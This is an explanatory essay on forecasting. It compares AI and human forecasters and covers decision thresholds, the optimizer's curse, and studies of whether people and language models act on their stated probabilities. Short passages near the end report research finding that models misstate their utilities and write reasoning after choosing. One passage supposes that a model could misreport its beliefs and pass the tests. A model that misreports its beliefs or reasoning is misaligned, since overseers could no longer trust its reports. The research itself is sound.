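*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The Pros' remaining lead is too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because the human forecasts are new and both sides answered the same questions.

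Machines have also begun to win open competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and a bot won it in September. (This doesn't refute their forecast, since events with a 15% probability should happen about one time in seven.) Bots also came second and fifth, but the cup has only about fifty questions, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

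The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible. In the formula above, this would mean that (*p* − *q*)² is already small for trained people and that *p*(1 − *p*) makes up nearly all of their score. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit if machines had only just caught up and were going to keep improving. A few more seasons should show which is right.

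None of these contests measures accuracy over long periods. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those that have resolved were short-range, and Metaculus's tournament questions resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is some reassurance that none of them blundered, but all three could have read the same sources and made the same mistake, as the superforecasters and the experts did about the Mathematical Olympiad.

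### Forecasts about acts not done

A consequentialist choosing between two acts needs to know how likely each outcome is under each act. She will do only one of them, so she can never check her forecast for the other against a result.

The forecasts a forecaster can check may mislead her about those she can't. Suppose a physician believes that her patients have a 90% chance of surviving if she gives them a certain drug and a 70% chance if she doesn't. She gives it to all of them, and 90% survive. By the usual test she is perfectly calibrated. But if 86% would have survived without the drug, she has overestimated its benefit by a factor of five. If its side effects are as bad as losing ten percentage points of survival, she was wrong every time she prescribed it, and she can't tell this from her record.

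If she gave the drug to patients chosen at random, she could check both forecasts against averages, though she would still see only one result for each patient. A government deciding whether to go to war does not have many similar cases to average.

Forecasting tournaments can include *conditional* questions, such as how likely a war is if the government sends troops to a border. The organisers score the forecast if the troops go and cancel the question if they don't. But a correct conditional forecast may still be the wrong number for a decision. Suppose the government has secret intelligence about which years are dangerous:

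| Kind of year | Share of years | How often the government sends troops | Chance of war with troops | Chance of war without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Sending troops reduces the risk of war in both dangerous and calm years. War would break out in 6.8% of years if the government always sent them and in 11.6% if it never did. But because the government sends troops mostly when there is danger, war breaks out in 21% of the years when they go and only 3.3% of the years when they don't. An outside forecaster without the government's intelligence would be perfectly calibrated if she gave those last two figures as her probabilities. A minister who took them as the effects of his two options would keep the troops at home and make war more likely.

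Machines seem to have had particular trouble with conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought that machines were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how machines compared with an average clever person. This evidence is second-hand, and the institute is working on a better test.

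Alexander recommends asking an AI the causal question directly. A prediction market needs a rule for deciding who has won, but an AI will answer without one. This may well be useful to the minister, although it also leaves him with no record of how often such answers are right. He has to infer their quality from the AI's success on other questions, which question writers choose partly because somebody will be able to check the answers.

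### Rare events

Scores also barely distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose one engineer says a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and another says 1 in 100,000. If the dam holds, the first scores 0.000001 and the second 0.0000000001, a difference of about a millionth. Superforecasters' lead of 0.017 in January was 17,000 times as large, and it took hundreds of questions to measure.

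If the dam fails, both engineers score almost 1. Metaculus's logarithmic score would distinguish them clearly in that case, because the second engineer gave failure a hundredth of the probability that the first did. If the dam holds, the logarithmic score hardly distinguishes them either. Under any scoring rule, telling the two forecasts apart requires observing a great many dams. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, there is still about a 5% chance that 3,000 independent dams would all hold.

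Forecasters can therefore do well in a tournament while ignoring small probabilities. Murphy's system never goes below 5% or above 95%, because he wanted to limit the damage when it is confidently wrong. If it gives 5% to an event that was never going to happen, its Brier score for that forecast is only 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. The engineer who should fill a reservoir slowly if the risk of failure is above 1% couldn't use this system, because its forecast would always be at least 5% and she would fill every reservoir slowly. Tournament scores can't show a consequentialist whether her estimates of tiny probabilities are right, which is a separate question from how much weight she should give to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

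### Which questions each now estimates better

Machines probably forecast better than people when they have a long series of numbers to extrapolate. By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bots lost to the Pros on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but beat them on numerical ones, of which there were only 21. A bot has also won a Metaculus finance competition.

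The best machines and the best people are about equally accurate at forecasting political and other one-off events in the next few months. Most agents are not superforecasters and can't hire one. The Hindustan Times reports that a human superforecast costs over $10,000 and takes a week. An AI answered Alexander's question about infections in five minutes for $8. Language models overtook the median member of the public on ForecastBench in 2025. So an ordinary person with an ordinary question about the next few months would usually do better to adopt a good machine's probability than to trust her own.

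People are probably still better than machines at forecasting the effects of alternative actions and at deciding what to forecast. Good Judgment says that in its trials, AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data that didn't exist. Nobody has a long enough record of machine forecasts to compare them with people's over periods of years, and the people in the 2022 tournament did not do well enough on questions about AI to set a high standard.

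Jill could ask a machine how many people will catch flu this winter and have good reason to believe the answer. If she asks what drug B would do to John, the machine's place on a leaderboard gives her much less reason to believe it, and she should ask whether anyone has run a trial.

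## How errors in the probabilities change the choice

An agent choosing between two acts suffers only from errors that lead her to the wrong one, whereas every error worsens a forecaster's score. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college that must decide whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who has passed none of her nine courses. The loss is 100 if the college supports her when she would have stayed anyway, and 1,000 if it does nothing and she drops out.

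### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the student will drop out without support, c₁ the cost of acting needlessly and c₂ the cost of failing to act when the college should have. Supporting her has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × c₁, and doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × c₂. The college should therefore support her if

(1 − *p*) × c₁ ≤ *p* × c₂

Adding *p* × c₁ to both sides gives c₁ ≤ *p* × (c₁ + c₂), so it should act when

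*p* ≥ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the two acts are equally good. Here it is 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 0.091.

Each cost is the difference between what the agent gets and the best she could have got in that situation, so the formula also fits choices between gains. For Jill's choice between drugs A and B, it gives 190 / (190 + 10), or 95%, the confidence she needed. The organiser of the charity event loses 480 if she holds it outdoors on a wet day and 1,600 if she holds it indoors on a dry one, so her threshold for the chance of dry weather is 480 / 2,080, or 23%. The estimates of 20% and 25% led to different decisions because they fall on either side of that threshold.

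The threshold can also depend on a second probability, the chance that support works. The college's figure of 1,000 assumes that support would keep the student enrolled. Suppose support always uses resources worth 100 and preventing a dropout is worth 1,100, for a net gain of 1,000 when it works. If support works only one time in four, giving it to a student who would otherwise leave gains 275 − 100 = 175 on average, and the threshold rises to 100 / 275, or 36%. A college that correctly put the student's risk at 20% but overestimated how often its tutors succeed could then support her when it shouldn't.

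### When a rough estimate is good enough

With the original costs, the expected losses are:

| Probability of dropping out | Expected loss with support | Expected loss without support | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 92 | 80 | No support |
| 0.10 | 90 | 100 | Support |
| 0.2 | 80 | 200 | Support |
| 0.6 | 40 | 600 | Support |

Two advisers can disagree widely about the student and still recommend the same act, as when they put the risk at 0.2 and 0.6. But if they put it at 0.08 and 0.10, they recommend different acts even though they almost agree about her.

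The second disagreement matters less than it seems to, because if the right probability is 0.08 and the college supports her anyway, it loses only 12 more than it had to. In general, the extra loss from choosing the wrong act is the difference between the right probability and the threshold, multiplied by c₁ + c₂. If the right probability is 0.6 but the college estimates 0.05 and so does nothing, the extra loss is 560.

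A rough estimate is therefore good enough when every probability the agent finds plausible is on the same side of the threshold. It is nearly good enough when the plausible range straddles the threshold but is narrow, because neither act can then be much worse than the other. It is dangerous when the range straddles the threshold and is wide. A college that can say only that the risk is between 0.02 and 0.6 might waste 78 by supporting the student or lose an avoidable 560 by ignoring her.

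Small losses add up if the agent repeats the error. A college that supports 10,000 students who each have a risk of 0.08 loses 120,000 more than it had to, so a policy can justify more careful estimates than a single case can.

A forecaster with a better Brier score can still lead to a worse decision. If she says 0.6 when the right probability is 0.2, she adds 0.16 to her expected score, a large error, but the college still makes the right choice. If she says 0.08 when the right probability is 0.10, she adds only 0.0004, and the college makes the wrong one. To know whether her estimates are good enough, a consequentialist has to look at her costs as well as her forecasting record.

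The example also has an awkward result for consequentialists who hold that only the act with the highest expected utility is right. On their view, supporting the student at a probability of 0.08 and ignoring her at 0.6 are both wrong. But the first mistake lowers expected utility by 12 and the second by 560, so classifying both acts only as wrong leaves out most of what the college would want to know about its errors.

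### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose the college puts the risk at 0.2 and could investigate further before deciding. Without more information, it would support the student, with an expected loss of 80. If it could find out for certain whether she would leave, it would always choose correctly and the loss would be 0. Perfect information is therefore worth at most 80, rather than the expected loss of 200 from doing nothing, because the college would support her without it.

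Real investigations are less reliable. Suppose a tutor's interview would identify 90% of the students who are going to leave but would also flag 20% of those who aren't. If the tutor flags the student, her risk rises to 53%, and if not, it falls to 3%, so the college would support her only if flagged. Its expected loss has two parts:

- Needless support: 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16
- Missed dropouts: 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20

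The total is 36 instead of 80, so the interview is worth up to 44.

Now suppose the interview identifies only 60% of the students who are going to leave. An unflagged student still has an 11% risk of leaving, which is above the threshold, so the college would support her whatever the tutor said. The interview therefore has no value to the college. Even information that improves an agent's probabilities a good deal has no value for her decision if it can't change her choice.

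These prices depend on the college's first estimate of 0.2, which may itself be poor. But even a college that has no idea how likely the student is to leave can reject any investigation that costs more than about 91, because the smaller of the two expected losses is largest at the threshold, where the two are equal. This partly answers the worry that an agent who stops calculating early must first estimate what more calculation would be worth.

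The ceiling holds only if the college chooses sensibly using the right probability. If the college is confident that the risk is 0.05 when its evidence supports 0.6, it will expect to lose 50 by doing nothing and will pay at most 50 to learn more, even though its expected loss on that evidence is 600. Agents who most need a better estimate may therefore be unwilling to pay for it.

### The optimizer's curse

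If the college's estimates are unbiased, its estimate for one student is as likely to be too high as too low. But when the college compares many options and picks the one that looks best, its estimate for that option tends to be too high.

Suppose a college is choosing between ten tutoring programmes. Each costs 115 per student and is really worth 100, so the college should buy none of them. It estimates each programme's expected utility from rough probabilities, and its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 20. The programme with the highest estimate very likely has a positive error. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate among ten equally good options is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. Here the highest estimate will be about 131 on average, so the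 college will buy that programme and lose 15 per student.

The curse gets worse with more options, but each added option makes less difference. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the average overestimate of the option that looks best can never be negative. Call that option L and the option that really is best R. L's estimate is at least as high as R's because L looks best, and L's true value is no higher than R's because R is best. L's overestimate is therefore at least as large as R's. Nobody picked R for its estimate, so its overestimate averages zero, and L's must average zero or more.

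The average overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, after a reader led them to an error in their simulation. The overestimate is 0.85 when the options are equally good. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, it falls to 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by two, it is 0.21, and she picks the best option 92% of the time. The original paper had put those last two overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades much more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought as the gaps between options grow.

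It also shrinks if the errors are shared. If the college has overestimated the dropout rate, all ten programmes look better than they are, but this has little effect on which one ranks first. The shared error remains, but choosing the maximum doesn't cause it.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, looked for the curse in 5,610 Californian highway contracts. The state usually chose the lowest bid, and it paid $27.65 billion for work that contractors had bid $24.88 billion for. The usual explanation for such overruns is that estimates are systematically too optimistic. To separate this optimism from the effect of selecting low bids, the researchers used the 131 projects with only one bidder, where the state had no selection to make. They attributed 67% of the overrun to selection (95% interval 49% to 82%) and 24% to systematic optimism, and left 9% unexplained.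 The method assumes that contractors bid in the same way when they have rivals. If they deliberately bid too low to beat competitors, the share attributed to selection includes some of the overrun caused by that underbidding.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but the decision itself may still be good. This is true if the college must buy one of the programmes and its estimates are all equally reliable. The highest estimate is then its best guide, and its only mistake is to expect too much. But the college could have kept its money, and it bought a bad programme because it compared an inflated estimate with an accurate price. Estimates also differ in reliability, and the curse can then change which option looks best.

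### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of tutoring programmes are normally distributed around a mean *m* with variance σ², and each estimate *v* has a normally distributed error with variance τ². (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value *x*, given the estimate, is proportional to

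exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(*v* − *x*)² / 2τ²)

This is highest where (*x* − *m*)² / σ² + (*v* − *x*)² / τ² is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (*x* − *m*) / σ² = (*v* − *x*) / τ², and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *m* + α(*v* − *m*), where α = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The resulting distribution is also normal, so its peak is its mean, and *x* is the programme's expected value given the estimate. The formula moves every estimate towards the prior mean, leaving a fraction α of the original distance. This fraction is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

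Suppose the college knows from experience that programmes are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Its estimates have an error of 20, so α = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. The programme that looked worth 131 is therefore worth about 106, and the college keeps its money.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a small pilot puts one new programme at 150, with an error of 20, and a large trial puts another at 125, with an error of 5. For the second programme, α is 100 / 125 = 0.8.

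| Programme | Estimate | α | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 150 | 0.2 | 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110 |
| Large trial | 125 | 0.8 | 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 120 |

*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* stresses that even an agent who is indifferent to risk should penalise the less certain estimate, because its expected value is lower. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that an agent who chooses by corrected values should not expect to be disappointed on average, provided she uses the right distributions, whatever their shape.

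In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing between 30 charities, half of them "speculative" and half "grounded". The true effects had the same spread in both groups, but the estimates for the speculative charities had errors four times as large. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities. With the correction, she chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and did better than with either simple strategy.

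In the simulation, the true effects of both kinds of charity had the same average and the same spread. If the true effects of speculative charities were also four times as spread out, α would be the same for both kinds and the correction would not favour either.

### GiveWell's argument about charities

GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, made a similar argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The piece is a reply to donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity came out highest. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, imagines someone who can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If she takes the guess literally, she funds the research and lets the child drown.

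Karnofsky also compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second. A beer-rating site he cites gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer. With that formula, three 5-star reviews give a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

He also considers estimates that become less reliable as they get larger. Suppose value is measured so that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an action has an estimated value of X and an error with a standard deviation of X. Then α = 1 / (1 + X²), and the corrected value is X / (X² + 1). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Once X exceeds 1, a donor should expect less from a charity the more it claims on such weak evidence.

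The result depends on the error growing with the estimate. If the error had a fixed size, a higher estimate would still mean a higher corrected value. The result also assumes that true values are normally distributed, which makes extreme ones extraordinarily rare. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment on the post that the effects of some actions are not normally distributed. If a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest, a donor should not shrink a high estimate so much.

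GiveWell concluded that donors should not rely entirely on explicit formulas and should generally prefer charities with strong evidence. Ord replied that this was an objection to miscalculated expected values, and that donors should still maximise the correct ones. He is right about the criterion of rightness, since the corrected figure is the charity's expected value on the evidence. But to use the formula as a decision procedure, a donor must now know how much charities differ and how wrong her estimates tend to be.

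GiveWell does not apply the formula. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that its researchers adjust the inputs to their calculations by judgement. For example, one study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their income as adults. Nobody had replicated this, and the effect seemed implausibly large, so the researchers multiply it by 0.13. They take the evidence for a seasonal malaria drug more or less at face value. They rejected a critic's proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, the 20th percentile of the possible results, because they had already marked down the weak evidence and would be penalising it twice.

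titotal suspects that GiveWell still favours uncertain programmes, because it adjusts each one separately and ignores the effect of choosing between them. But if the adjusted figures really are expected values given all the evidence, choosing the highest introduces no further bias. The doubt should be about whether 0.13 is the right number, and GiveWell admits that it can't check, because it never observes the true effect.

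### Whether the correction only moves the problem

The correction replaces one uncertain estimate with several. In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution straightforward. Chris Smith, who had worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He calls the solution a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for an apparently simple answer that turns out to be harder than the original problem. An agent could work out *m*, σ and τ from a long record of past estimates and true values, but donors comparing unfamiliar causes have no such record. Karnofsky had proposed relying on an intuitive prior, and Smith answers that this is ordinary good judgement described in mathematical terms.

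The objection fails where there are records. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the quantities they needed from past contracts, even though they never saw the true costs of the bids the state rejected. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a correction of this kind reduced bias in online experiments at Meta more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

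An agent without records can use her estimates to infer σ² if she knows the variance of her errors, τ². If her errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is σ² + τ². A college whose estimates have a variance of 500 and an error variance of 400 can therefore infer that σ² is about 100. With only ten programmes, however, the figure of 500 would be so uncertain that σ² could easily be 0 or 300.

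The best reply to Smith is that an agent who refuses to make the correction is still guessing, because taking an estimate at face value sets α to 1. That is right only if the estimate contains no error or the prior is uninformative. A rough correction is often better. If the college knows the prior mean and α should be 0.2, any value it picks between 0 and 1 will give a smaller average squared error than the raw estimate. With α at 0.2, its guess of 100 for the average programme could also be wrong by as much as 22 before the raw estimate from the pilot became more accurate. The margin for error is smaller when the evidence is good. If α should be 0.8, a college that guesses anything below 0.6 does worse than one that makes no correction.

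The college needs the correction only to choose between programmes, so the earlier point about thresholds applies here too. It preferred the programme with the large trial because it thought true values had a standard deviation of 10. It would prefer the programme with the small pilot only if the standard deviation were above about 19. If the college is sure the standard deviation is below that, it can choose without knowing the exact figure.

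Errors in the probabilities may change which charity a donor chooses. David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, started from an official estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that only the best 5% of these charities achieve it. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one spends about $260 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, it spends about $4,500. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $1,000 would choose differently in the two cases, and nobody had the data to tell which case was closer to the truth.

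## Whether agents act on the probabilities they state

The college's calculation works only if its estimate of the student's risk stays the same when the costs change and its decision follows from both the estimate and the costs. If dropouts became twice as expensive, the college should be more willing to support her, but it should not consider her more likely to leave. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people meet these conditions, and AI researchers have recently begun testing language models.

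### Wishful thinking

In 1953 Francis Irwin had students guess whether the next card from a deck of ten would be marked. They knew how many cards were marked. They guessed "marked" more often when a marked card would win them a point than when it would lose them one.

A student who thinks the chances are even may as well guess the outcome she hopes for, so her guess doesn't show that she thinks it more likely. In a series of studies published in 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu asked for probabilities instead. They showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. People gave no higher probabilities when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In another study, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't.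 The first group did not judge a large move more likely than the second group did.

People's desires affect their predictions more when they have to interpret the evidence. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When they learned their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Pairs who learned their roles before reading also failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the other pairs.

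Fear can have a similar effect. In five experiments with 1,714 people, Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found that participants were worse at recognising a visual pattern when it signalled a possible electric shock or loss of money. This bias was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous, and it disappeared when they signalled possible gains.

Serious outcomes can also push estimates the other way. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed people a clear display of how likely a preventable event was, and found that they judged it more likely when it would be disastrous than when it would be fairly harmless. The researchers suggest that people raise their estimates because underestimating a preventable disaster is worse than overestimating it. That is sensible if the number is a warning, but in an expected-utility calculation it counts the seriousness twice, as the doctors' estimates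 of pneumonia may have done. A consequentialist also can't apply a standard correction, because a bad outcome sometimes raises people's estimates and sometimes lowers them.

### Decision weights

People can also misuse a probability they haven't distorted. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the certain 3,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

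No utilities are consistent with preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 and also preferring a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, someone who prefers the certain 3,000 must have U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × U(3,000) > 0.2 × U(4,000), so she should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, *prospect theory*, multiplies each utility by a *decision weight* instead of a probability. In 1992 they estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. For a gamble with a single prize, the weight given to a probability *p* was

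w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.055 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Someone with these weights, for whom every pound has the same value, would pay up to £55 for a 1% chance of winning £1,000, even though the expected value is £10. She could do this even if she correctly says that her chance of winning is 1%.

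In a replication published in 2020, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered the 1979 questions. The original result recurred for 94% of the questions, though some of the effects were smaller. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that such choices conflict with expected utility theory but don't show which of its assumptions has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people might have no settled preference between some of the gambles.

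The direction of the error also depends on how people learned the odds. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. Of those who read a description of the gamble, 36% chose it, compared with 88% of those who learned about it by sampling its results. The second group seems to have given too little weight to the 20% chance of getting nothing, partly because they drew only small samples, in which a rare outcome may not appear at all. A doctor who reads that a side effect affects one patient in a hundred may therefore be too cautious, while a colleague who relies only on what she has seen in her own patients may be too relaxed.

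The researchers chose the odds in all these experiments. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) tested whether people act on probabilities they estimate themselves. Their subjects played 14 two-person games with three options each, and stated how likely the other player was to choose each option. The subjects failed to choose the best option given their stated probabilities in almost half of the games, compared with the two-thirds expected from choosing at random.

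### Changing only the payoffs

Yamin and colleagues, whose study supplied the college example, ran a similar test on six small language models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. For each case, they gave each model only the evidence, asked for a probability five times and averaged the answers. Then they started a new conversation with the same evidence and a set of payoffs, and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs, which set decision thresholds between 9% and 91%, and eight wordings, which presented the same choice as insurance, a bet, a guaranteed payment and so on.

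This design separates two kinds of failure. Suppose a model estimates from the evidence alone that the student has a 5% chance of dropping out, and the threshold is 9%.

- It sees the costs, says 25% and supports her. The decision follows from its stated belief, but the belief has moved for no good reason.
- It still says 5% but supports her anyway. The belief is stable and the decision contradicts it.
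- It says 25% and does nothing. The two errors cancel, and anyone who checked only the decision would mark it as correct.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same answer. Random decisions would contradict it half the time. The larger models were hardly any more consistent than the smaller ones.

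The models' beliefs also shifted when the payoffs appeared. A model's answers vary a little even when the question stays the same, so the researchers measured this noise and removed it. If *D* is the average shift and *F* is the shift that noise alone would produce, the excess is √(*D*² − *F*²). For example, an average shift of 0.20, when noise accounts for 0.12, leaves an excess of 0.16. For the six models, the excess was between 0.16 and 0.24, which is enough to move the student from one side of the college's threshold to the other.

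Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models make decisions that fit their own probabilities, which they then contradicted only 5–8% of the time. The smaller models still contradicted theirs in at least 15% of cases, even when the prompt included a worked example. Neither reasoning nor an example reliably kept beliefs stable across the six models, and the excess shift ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

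### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that each paired the model's own original probability with the decision that minimised expected cost given that probability. The examples never included the true outcomes, so the training could teach a model to act on its estimates but not to make better ones.

For models that answered directly, this cut the excess shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12, and every model contradicted itself less often. The three models that were already fairly consistent misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases when they also used reasoning and the wording was familiar.

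The two repairs failed on different kinds of unfamiliar cases. The models applied payoffs about as well to new subjects as to familiar ones. But when the training had left out a whole class of payoffs, such as bets and trades, the models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of cases. Three of the models that reasoned did worse on unfamiliar classes than they had by reasoning before the training. New wordings hardly affected the stability of the models' beliefs, but those beliefs shifted two or three times as much on new subjects as on familiar ones.

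The models seem to have learned to handle particular descriptions of a decision better than they learned the underlying rule. This seriously limits their practical use, because real decisions come in wordings they weren't trained on.

In a further test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that supporting the student takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to give a probability, identify the missing cost and decline to decide. Without training, models that answered directly correctly identified what, if anything, was missing only 11–43% of the time. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But models trained to check for missing costs still made the wrong decision in 12–27% of cases where both costs were given. For five of the six models, the best arrangement used one copy to check the problem and another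 to decide, and it gave a fully correct response 88–99% of the time.

### More capable models

Larger models seem considerably more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For each case, the researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then tested whether that number predicted the other answers.

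When one of the most capable models gave different answers in two cases, the inferred belief ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best models for a probability once worked nearly as well, providing over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers.

They also presented equivalent decisions in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, told that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. All three have a threshold of 20%. The weaker models often required a higher probability before they took the bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and they also followed the thresholds in their instructions most closely.

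These results don't contradict those for the small models, because the two teams tested different models and measured different things. A model that consistently acts only above 40% when its instructions set the threshold at 20% is perfectly predictable but uses the wrong threshold. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder also estimated a separate threshold for each question, so a belief that rose whenever the payoffs looked like a bet could appear in their results as a lower threshold. Their evidence is strong that the best models' answers depend on something like a single belief, but weaker on whether that belief stays the same when the payoffs change.

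Even a capable model may not have a single probability for a case. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. If a user takes a probability from one conversation and a decision from another, the decision may rest on a different probability.

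Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a stricter test that requires no assumption about what a model values. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in only some of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model used, the patients it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. The researchers tested four models on four medical problems, and in all 16 combinations the decisions contained extra information about who was ill, though the amount was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5–6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

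The same models' probabilities often violated the laws of probability, and a model that did well on one test did not necessarily do well on the other. A model that passed both could still be misreporting its beliefs, and the researchers accept that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would pass.

The reasoning an agent writes alongside a decision does not always lead to that decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined about 1,000 choices between moving up, down, left and right, and found that models wrote a substantial part of their reasoning after settling on a move. They had changed their preference six times on average before settling, so some of the reasoning did contribute to the decision.

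### The costs behind a decision

An agent that acts on its probabilities also needs to know its own utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked the same four models how bad a missed illness was compared with a false alarm, and how bad it was to leave a case undecided. It then inferred the utilities that best explained the models' decisions. The inferred utilities accounted for 61–82% of the decisions, while the utilities the models reported for the task as a whole accounted for 24–58%. The models generally exaggerated how much weight they gave to missed illness.

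Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. Its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a later study of emergency triage, was more encouraging. It found that capable models do adjust their recommendations to the costs in their instructions.

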